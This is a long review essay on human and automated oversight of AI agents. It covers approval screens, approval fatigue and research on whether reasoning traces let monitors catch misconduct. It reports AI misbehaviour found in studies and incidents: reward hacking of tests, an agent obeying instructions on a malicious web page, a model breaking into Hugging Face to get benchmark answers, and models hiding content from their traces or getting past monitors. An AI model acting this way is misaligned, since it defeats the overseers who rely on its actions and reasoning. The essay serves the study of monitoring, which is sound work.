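Explanations that contrasted the AI's suggestion with the choice the person was predicted to make taught people more about the task than one-sided explanations did, but did not change how often they followed bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people with any kind of AI help got 14% of answers right, compared with 29% for people who did the same tasks without it.

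This result is disappointing, but the experiment gave contrastive explanations little chance to expose an error. The AI's wrong suggestions were the mistakes people were most likely to make, and the AI compared each with another wrong answer, so a participant who weighed the two carefully would still have picked a wrong one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest this may explain the result. The 58% also includes people who would have made the same mistake without any advice.

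So the comparison has to include an alternative that might be better than the system's choice. In the loan example, referring the application to a loan officer might have been better than refusing it.

People who understand a task better should catch more errors in the long run, which is a reason to value what participants learned. The experiment didn't test this, because the last five tasks had no AI suggestions to reject.

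Researchers also can't find out which content works by asking people what they like. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) had laypeople rate six kinds of explanation for decisions such as loan approvals and diagnoses. Contrastive explanations were not generally the most preferred or the easiest to understand. But in the exercise experiment, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, so people's preferences are not strong evidence of whether an explanation works.

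### Showing what other choices would have produced

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented case to show how an answer can be correct for the request as written but wrong for the person who made it. A teacher asks an AI agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and six adults, checks that the price matches the website, and tells the agent to buy them. On arrival the teacher has to pay a surcharge, because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. Seeing the price for non-residents would reveal the problem, but checking the agent's steps against the website wouldn't.

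They tested the idea on 48 people who knew some statistics but were not experts. Each participant considered two questions, one of which was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses of the same data, with results ranging from positive to negative. On one question, participants saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. On the other, they saw either three analyses (the highest, lowest and median) or all nine.

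Participants stated their beliefs before and after. The researchers then calculated how far each person had moved towards an extreme result:

weight = (belief after − belief before) / (result shown − belief before).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight was 0.28 lower when people could see other analyses, a large standardised effect of −0.63 (95% interval −0.99 to −0.24). The researchers departed from their registered plan by discarding some very high and very low weights, because a few participants gave implausible answers.

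The improvement took more effort from people, who spent 138 seconds longer on the version with several analyses and found it more demanding. Showing nine analyses instead of three seemed to reduce the weight a little further (−0.20), but the interval ran from −0.74 to 0.34, so the extra six may have made no difference. For an overseer with limited time, three well-chosen analyses seem better than nine.

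The experiment is good evidence that seeing alternative analyses tempers people's belief in one result, but weaker evidence that it helps them catch errors, because none of the analyses was wrong. "Overreliance" meant trusting one defensible result more than the spread of results justified. Participants who saw a single analysis also got the most misleading one available, whereas an agent would often pick one nearer the middle of the range. Alternatives can also be misused, as when one participant settled on the analysis that best matched what they already believed.

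A smaller result is more relevant to the debate about rejected options. When the researchers asked what participants would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative, such as another variable to control for. Ten others said vaguely that they would change the variables or the model, and one said they were too rusty to think of suitable methods. Overseers who choose the alternatives themselves are protected against a system that offers only weak ones, but many won't think of any. The alternatives in this experiment came from expert analysts, and it is still unknown whether people would benefit as much from a list the agent drew up itself.

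### Reviewing an agent's steps

Agents usually explain their work by listing what they did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies, each with 12 participants, in which employees of a large technology company reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code.

In the first, people used the agent's existing display, which lists every step and stores screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The person and agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them found the right answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items as added to an online shopping cart. The participant believed the log, although the cart in the browser contained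 two.

The second study tried three shorter displays of finished tasks. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary that cited its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Each display came with its own tasks, so the ranking may only mean that some tasks were harder. The reasons people gave for accepting wrong answers are more informative, and the most common was that the process seemed reasonable. One participant wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

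A sensible plan is poor evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly. The flowchart showed the plan most clearly but hid the places where the execution had failed. However, people disliked not being able to see the process, and they went back to the full record more often when they used the checklist.

In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table are calculated from the averages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

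| | Original display | With linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, entirely because people rejected two fewer right answers. They caught the same number of errors as before, but faster, and when they missed one they were more confident that nothing was wrong. Someone who has doubts about an answer may look again or ask a colleague, so misplaced confidence could do harm that the accuracy figures don't capture.

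The sample is too small to estimate any of these differences precisely. The interval for the effect on confidence runs from almost nothing (0.01) to very large (1.88). Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

The checklist's green ticks probably contributed to the false confidence. A tick appeared beside a requirement whenever the agent's record listed it as met, even if the record was wrong. People could use the links to check the claim, but the tick suggested that someone already had. Advocates of checkable accounts would reply that the evidence should therefore come from a separate recorder, as it does in the Cumulative Consent Ledger.

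### Adding facts and arranging them

The ledger is the approval screen that tells a reviewer, for example, that an attachment contains raw invoice rows. Hossain and colleagues compared it with three simpler screens in an experiment with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen and decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Two of the screens contained the same facts, but one listed them in chronological order and the other organised them around the consequence of the action.

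| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, including files and recipients | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised as a ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

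Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Between the first screen and the third, unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points. Organising the same facts as a ledger was associated with a further fall of 8.3 points, or 7.9 after statistical adjustment. The interval for the adjusted figure runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the ledger format may have had no effect on safety, although it seemed to save a few seconds.

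The ledger showed no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each format. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files. That is plausible, but 30 requests are too few to establish it. People using the log did better on these chains than on their other requests.

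People also approved fewer safe requests with the ledger, and how much that matters depends on how common unsafe requests are. Suppose, as in the earlier approval example, that approving an unsafe action counts as a loss of 10 and blocking a safe one as a loss of 1. If one request in ten is unsafe, the error rates in the table imply a loss of about 63 per 100 requests with the short description and 37 with the ledger. If only one in 100 is unsafe, the losses are about 14 and 16, so the ledger is slightly worse, and approving everything would give a loss of only 10. The ranking could easily change, because the difference in safe approvals is small and uncertain, and people would probably behave differently if violations were rare. But half of the requests in the experiment were violations, a much higher share than most reviewers will see.

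The experiments in this section used very different tasks, and most of them changed several things at once. The aquarium researchers' display of alternatives had a new layout as well as new results, and their checklist came with highlighting, links and summaries. The comparison of log and ledger rearranged the facts without adding any. The exercise experiment best isolated the effect of an explanation's content, but when the AI erred, neither of the exercises participants compared was correct.

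Even so, the comparisons show a rough pattern. People became less accepting of the AI's choices when a display gave them facts they didn't have, such as the user's instructions, the history of a file or the results of other analyses. They caught few or no extra errors when a display rearranged facts that were already available or contained a more skilful argument for the AI's choice. These few comparisons can't establish a rule, and I expect exceptions where the available record is too long for anyone to read. But the pattern suggests that designers should first ask what the reviewer can't already see.

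### Approval fatigue

All of these experiments used sessions of an hour or less, with people who had agreed to spend that time reviewing. Daily work is different. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

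According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also ran a more informative test, using commands known to be dangerous. Hyrax, a blog that reported on the test, says that people stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier stopped 89%, and its rate didn't fall as the session went on.

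Anthropic published its results while arguing for automated review, and catch rates alone are not enough to compare reviewers, because a reviewer that blocks a lot will also catch a lot. But the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fading attention.

Approval prompts give people little reason to stay alert. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Products use their most detailed displays only for file changes and whole plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user's settings had approved the action automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3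 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they had become less careful over time, and 21% that they approved by default. People tend to overstate how careful they are in such surveys, so the true figures may be worse. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. They seem to save their attention for riskier requests, and a prompt that makes the stakes obvious could help them do this well.

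Another remedy is to ask people for approval less often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each action. For a second group, a model handled some actions and passed the rest to the user. A third group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

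The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people who set them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people who reviewed each action individually. The people who set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group.

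Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because this group saw fewer prompts than the first. Setting rules may have made people feel that the remaining requests were already under control, though Yan didn't test this. The groups were not fully comparable, since 19 of the 35 people who set rules joined after random assignment had ended. Some of the approvals were probably sensible. Most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome.

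It is therefore hard in practice to improve prompts without also reducing their number. Users of the ledger took a median of 33 seconds per decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who face hundreds of prompts in a session, and at that speed 200 prompts would take almost two hours. Few people would accept that, so a full account is realistic only for a small share of an agent's actions, and something other than the person's own attention has to select those actions.

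## Whether written reasoning lets monitors detect misconduct

If people can review only a small share of an agent's actions, an automated monitor is the obvious way to choose which ones. It doesn't get tired, and it can read the agent's reasoning trace as well as its actions. But traces are often incomplete and sometimes false, so researchers disagree about how much a monitor can rely on them.

Some argue that a reasoning trace helps a monitor only if it is faithful. Others reply that it only has to reveal the property the monitor is looking for, such as an agent's interest in deleting its log. The disagreement matters most when a trace contains nothing suspicious, because the overseer then has to judge whether the agent would have written down a bad intention if it had one.

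### The case for reading traces

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that reasoning traces are incomplete but argue that monitors can still use them to catch misconduct. The paper's signatories include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI. Korbak and colleagues reason that training rewards the final answer and mostly doesn't reward or penalize the trace, so a model that has learned not to reveal bad intentions in its answers may still write them in its trace. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after reading a malicious web page.

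Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might write down what it is planning:

- Necessity. Some tasks are too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning.
- Propensity. On easier tasks, the model may still tend to write its reasoning out, although it doesn't need to.

The argument from necessity depends on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes numbers through its layers in one direction, so a late layer can't send its results back to an early one. Those results can reach the early layers only through the text, because the model processes each token it has written from the first layer up. If a line of reasoning has too many consecutive steps for one pass through the layers, the model therefore has to pass intermediate results through the trace.

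Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't guarantee that a monitor will detect misconduct. Korbak and colleagues expect people to be able to read what models write, since models learn to write from human text, but they acknowledge that models might write down only the harmless part of their reasoning. Some dangerous actions also require little reasoning. An agent can delete a log with one command, so a monitor would learn that the agent wanted to do so only if the agent tended to write such things down.

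How often misconduct shows up in written reasoning affects what an overseer can conclude from a clean trace much more than from a suspicious one. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 runs involve misconduct, and that a warning sign appears in the traces of 80% of those runs and 1% of honest ones. Then about 45% of runs with the sign involve misconduct, compared with about one in 490 runs without it. If the sign appears in only 30% of runs with misconduct, about 23% of runs with the sign still involve misconduct, so it remains a good reason to investigate. But about one in 140 runs without the sign now involves misconduct, which is not much better than the rate of one in 100 among all runs.

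Korbak and colleagues call monitoring a model's written reasoning fragile, since developers could easily weaken it by accident. Rewarding a model for short or inoffensive reasoning traces may teach it to leave things out. They don't recommend for or against showing traces to the public, because companies might feel pressure to train models to produce traces that look safe.

### Experiments with hints

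Hint experiments such as Young's measure how often a model writes down what influenced it. Almost nine in ten of Young's traces mentioned the misleading hint the model had followed. Li and colleagues found such a mention in 73% of a small, selected set.

*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight kinds of hint on six open-weight models, with questions about mathematics, science and ethics. When the researchers inserted a wrong answer as the model's own earlier work, the models readily acknowledged it. They disclosed least when they used information they weren't supposed to have, which was the situation closest to real misconduct. On the ethics questions, hints of that kind swayed 66.4% of the answers from Qwen3-4B and 82.1% of those from the larger Qwen3-14B.

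None of these figures is a good estimate of how often a model would disclose serious misconduct. A model doesn't need to reason to follow a hint, so the experiments measure only what models tend to write. Korbak and colleagues make the same criticism of faithfulness tests in general, which mostly use simple questions and don't separate whether models tend to write out their reasoning from whether they need to.

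A monitor can also read an honest trace and draw the wrong conclusion. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the model openly used a misleading hint in the question's metadata, and the monitor judged this a reasonable use of the information provided. In another example, the model's answer gave an invented justification for the hinted option, but the monitor still flagged it.

More often, the monitor objected to harmless responses. Yang and colleagues score this with two products. Let *F* be the share of responses that the monitor flags, *H* the share of answers that change to the hinted option and *K* the share that stay the same despite the hint. Then

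missed misconduct = (1 − *F*) × *H*,

false alarms = *F* × *K*.

The score for false alarms reached 54.7% for Qwen3-14B, while missed misconduct was low. But these formulas are accurate only if the monitor flags changed and unchanged answers at the same rate, and a good monitor should flag changed answers more often. Suppose 20% of answers change to the hinted option, 70% stay the same, and a perfect monitor flags exactly the 20%. It would score 16% for missed misconduct and 14% for false alarms, although it made no mistakes.

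The basic finding probably survives this objection. To score 54.7%, the monitor must have flagged at least that share of responses, but hints changed only about 20% to 27% of answers, so many of the flags must have been false alarms. Yang and colleagues think the monitor reacted to suspicious phrases without considering what the model did in the end. The monitor was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, and a better one might do much better. Yang and colleagues also trained a monitor to support its judgements with evidence from the trace, and it gave the best balance between false alarms and missed cases for six of the eight kinds of hint.

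How much false alarms matter depends on the response to a flag. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the model is just made to try again, which takes little effort. If every flag goes to a person, the false alarms would soon cause the same approval fatigue the monitor was meant to prevent.

### What traces add to actions

A monitor that can detect misconduct from an agent's actions alone doesn't need the agent's written reasoning. To measure how much the reasoning adds, researchers compare monitors given only the actions with monitors given both. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish results for monitors given the actions alone, the reasoning alone, and both. Anthropic publishes comparisons with and without the reasoning on one set of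 sabotage tests. The three companies use different tasks and measures, so their results aren't directly comparable.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published the best figures from outside the large developers. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), agents worked on a main task while trying to complete a second one unnoticed. Access to GPT-5's reasoning traces raised the rate at which monitors caught it by over 50 percentage points. Access to Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces made much less difference.

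The result for GPT-5 is strong evidence that traces can help monitors a great deal, whether or not the traces are faithful. The result for Claude is harder to interpret because METR's monitors often caught it without the trace, so the trace could add little. Davies and Bearman make a similar point about changes over time. If traces start to help monitors less, the traces may have become less informative, or monitors may have become better at judging actions.

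In 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, to get the answers to a benchmark test. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. That is plausible, but it is a company's judgement about what its own product would have done.

### Summaries instead of traces

METR says another possible reason for the weak result with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is that its monitors had GPT-5's full traces but only summaries of Claude's. Li and colleagues warn that summaries may leave out hedging and backtracking, but they did not test whether this makes monitors miss misconduct.

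METR's comparison changed both the agent and the form of its reasoning, so it can't separate their effects. A direct test would give the same monitor the same runs twice, once with the full traces and once with the provider's summaries, and compare how much misconduct it caught. It is reasonable to suspect that summaries make misconduct harder to detect, but nobody has run such a test with leading models to measure the effect.

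The problem mostly affects customers and outside auditors, since a developer can run its monitors on the full traces of its own models. Davies and Bearman recommend giving the full traces to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government evaluators. Developers have reasons to withhold the traces from the general public, since competitors could train models on them and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the answer leaves out. Limited access has some precedent, as several developers shared full traces with METR for a pilot risk assessment.

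### A jury with all the evidence

Monitors can fail even when they have the full trace. Li and colleagues tested a monitor with about as much help as possible. DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight model, analysed 200 pieces of code to decide whether each had a security flaw, what kind it was and whether an attacker could exploit it.

Li and colleagues first looked for a connection between the written reasoning and the computation. They could tell from the model's internal numbers whether a trace included steps such as identifying a flaw. This was weak evidence of a connection, because the model was rereading its own trace at the time, and a simple program using only the text did about as well. They then found the pattern in the internal numbers that best indicated that the model had identified a flaw, and replaced it with its average value while the model worked. The model's verdict changed in 15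 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they did the same to random patterns. Of the 27 traces that had identified a flaw, 13 no longer did. The evidence is modest, and they don't present it as proof that the traces were faithful.

They then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to assess the analyses. Each juror received the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer, and the jurors' combined votes labeled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. On 59 cases set aside for the test, the jury agreed with the human label 42% of the time. Labeling every analysis correct would have matched the human label 53% of the time. The jury also fell short of this baseline on analyses by two other models.

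In one case, the model wrongly claimed that hidden null characters (which mark the end of text in the C programming language) would make a program reserve too little memory. The functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so the program reserves enough. The explanation sounded coherent and the jury accepted it, but two human reviewers rejected the analysis.

The jury scored below a baseline that labels every analysis correct, but that baseline scores well only because most of the analyses were correct, and it would never catch an error. More seriously, the jury itself missed most errors. Across the three models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, and usually rated them "partially correct" or better. When the researchers required it to quote code for each condition an attack depends on, it called almost nothing correct.

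Two people given the same material agreed moderately, scoring 0.56 where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, which suggests the task was difficult but not impossible. The jury's agreement with each of them was about 0.15. Its most capable member was GPT-5.4, and Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 to make better monitors. The experiment also concerned honest mistakes in technical reasoning, which may be harder for a monitor to recognise than cheating that a trace openly mentions.

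A monitor's failure to detect misconduct is poor evidence that the reasoning trace was unfaithful. A developer who assumes the trace was at fault might train its model to write longer traces instead of building the better monitor it needs.

### A monitor that didn't need the trace

The monitor succeeded in the second experiment. Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B 398 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that an expert endorsed a wrong option. The model chose that option 112 times when given the hint. In 48 of those cases, it had answered correctly without the hint, so the hint had plausibly changed its answer. For example, it correctly said that a speech by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem concerned pilgrimages, but switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when told that a Stanford professor preferred that answer.

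GPT-5.4 then acted as the monitor. It was given the question, the trace, the final answer and the correct answer, and it correctly identified whether the answer had been changed in all 22 cases. However, all 11 changed answers were wrong and all 11 unchanged answers were correct, so it could have classified every case by checking the final answer against the correct one. The result therefore provides no evidence that the trace helped.

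The researchers also tried to find where in the model the hint had its effect. They copied internal numbers from a run without the hint into a run with it, and measured how far this restored the model's preference for the correct option:

*R* = (*m*(patched) − *m*(hinted)) / (*m*(clean) − *m*(hinted)).

Here *m* is the margin by which the model scores the correct option above the hinted one. An *R* of 1 means the copied numbers completely undid the hint's effect, and 0 means they did nothing. In seven such tests, the researchers did not find any small part of the model where the copying reliably restored more of the preference for the correct option in changed cases than in unchanged ones. The hint's effect may be spread across the network, or these methods may be too crude to find it. So nobody can say whether the traces that mention the professor describe the professor's influence correctly.

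A better test of the trace would use cases in which the final answer can't show whether the model misbehaved. For example, a monitor could try to distinguish runs in which the model chose the hinted option because of the hint from runs in which it would have made the same mistake anyway. The final answer would be the same in both, so only the trace could help the monitor tell them apart.

Li and colleagues want researchers to specify, for every claim about monitoring, which property they tested, what the monitor saw, and which links between the computation, the trace, the output and the monitor's verdict they only assumed. Their example is a university that wants to know whether a tutoring assistant gives in to false claims of authority. Their results would support using the monitor to flag answers swayed by such claims in similar cases, but not showing students the trace as an account of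 how the assistant reached its answer.

### Replaying the run

Tests like the jury experiment depend on human labels, which can be wrong. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) instead score an AI supervisor by acting on its diagnosis. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. When an agent fails a task, the supervisor reads the record of the agent's actions and their results, then proposes a replacement for one action.

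The test then works as follows:

1. Restore the simulation to the moment just before the chosen step.
2. Carry out the replacement action and let the same agent finish the task, five times over.
3. Return to the same moment, repeat the agent's original action and let it finish, again five times.
4. Subtract the success rate in step 3 from the success rate in step 2.

The third step is a control for luck, since agents often succeed on a second attempt by chance. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random points without correcting anything, 27.7% of the attempts succeeded.

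One agent failed because it didn't send a customer a complete email about their compensation. Nine of the 13 models tested proposed a better email. With these emails, the agent succeeded in at least four of five attempts, compared with one of five when it repeated the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed all five attempts, compared with three successes in five with the original refund. A benchmark that gave partial credit for naming a nearby step would have rewarded Gemini's diagnosis, even though the change made the agent fail more often.

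Grok 4.7 achieved the largest improvement over 62 failures, at 51.3 percentage points. The differences between the 13 models were too uncertain to rank them.

Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs as they happened. Each supervisor saw every irreversible action, such as a refund, before the agent carried it out, and could replace one action per run. They mixed the 62 failing runs with 25 that were going to succeed. Each supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the failing runs and in one to eight of the others, so the supervisors were fairly good at telling when a run needed help.

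Choosing the right correction at the right time was harder. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate of the failing runs by 45.2 points when it diagnosed them afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised them live. It often stepped in early to make the agent read a document or an order, and the agent could still make the original mistake later. The three other models that did both jobs showed no clear difference between them. A model that is good at investigating incidents may therefore be worse at preventing them, but one case doesn't show that this is common.

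These agents were making honest mistakes, so the results don't measure how well a supervisor would handle misconduct. Replay also requires restoring the environment exactly, which is usually impossible after an agent sends a real email or issues a real refund. But for recorded runs in a simulation, replay can be used to check a monitor's findings about a trace.

### Models that write less down

The argument from necessity is weaker now than it was in 2025. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, and Taylor and colleagues add that some have weakened faster than they expected. The clearest example is the rise mentioned earlier, from 6 to 40 minutes, in the difficulty of mathematics problems that models can solve without written working.

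The jump from 6 minutes to 40 is large, at nearly three doublings. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of task models can complete without a trace had doubled roughly every year. The two studies used different measures, so the comparison is rough. Ward and colleagues also note that the length of task models can complete with a trace has doubled every few months, so models should still need to write out their reasoning for many long tasks. But planning to hide a mistake is probably much easier than 40 minutes of competition mathematics.

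OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures two abilities that should make a model harder to monitor. The first is the ability to reason without a written trace, which improves as the model gets better at predicting text in its initial training, and with some changes to its architecture. The second is the ability to control what the trace contains, which can increase with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or with training on text written by other models.

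OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, and a model that can control its trace may never use that ability to hide anything. The first cause is still worrying because better text prediction is one of developers' main goals. They are unlikely to give up better pretraining, though they could give up a risky architecture.

Models' control over their reasoning traces has changed quickly. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described models' poor control as good news for monitoring, and found that control fell with more training after the initial stage. The November study suggests that this was not a general rule. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models would do this without being told.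 Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that such reasoning can mislead monitors. AISI also found that recent models got past monitors that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did.

Tests of monitoring also show the decline for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning trace. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths, even for monitors with the full context. Access to Astra's actions therefore did not make up for what its trace left out.

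### Recurrent depth

Some of the change in Astra may come from its architecture. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model reason further without putting the intermediate steps into words. Such models typically pass their internal numbers through some of the same layers several times before writing the next token. This design would undermine the argument from necessity, because results could return to an earlier layer without passing through the text.

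The same report describes Astra's use of the technique as limited. Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputes the reporting. According to Mills, the company says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional. Davies and Bearman write that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that Astra has a looped architecture, and that nobody has confirmed that any leading model reasons entirely without text.

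Safety researchers are more worried about where the technique could lead than about its present use. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but that OpenAI could now increase hidden reasoning enormously. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt fears that models will eventually do almost all their reasoning out of sight. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that keeping reasoning traces monitorable is a core goal of the company's research, but he expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

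Other models share Astra's problem, though the evidence from other companies is more mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models but still legible and informative. After adjusting for length, Argon had no more control over its trace than an earlier Gemini model. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control than an earlier Mythos model, but Anthropic's more powerful models have been doing somewhat better on the company's own audits of unfaithful reasoning.

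OpenAI has responded partly by monitoring more, and now checks for misconduct whenever an outside customer's copy of Astra uses tools. AISI also still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* is more pessimistic and predicts that trace monitoring will very probably no longer serve its current purpose within a year.

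Davies and Bearman hope that regular disclosure will give developers a reason to protect their traces, since each may hesitate to accept the drawbacks unless it knows its competitors will too. But in their own example, OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline, attracted a good deal of criticism and released the model anyway. Developers therefore need to repeat the tests for each new model, because a monitor that caught most of GPT-5's misconduct by reading its traces may catch much less of Astra's.
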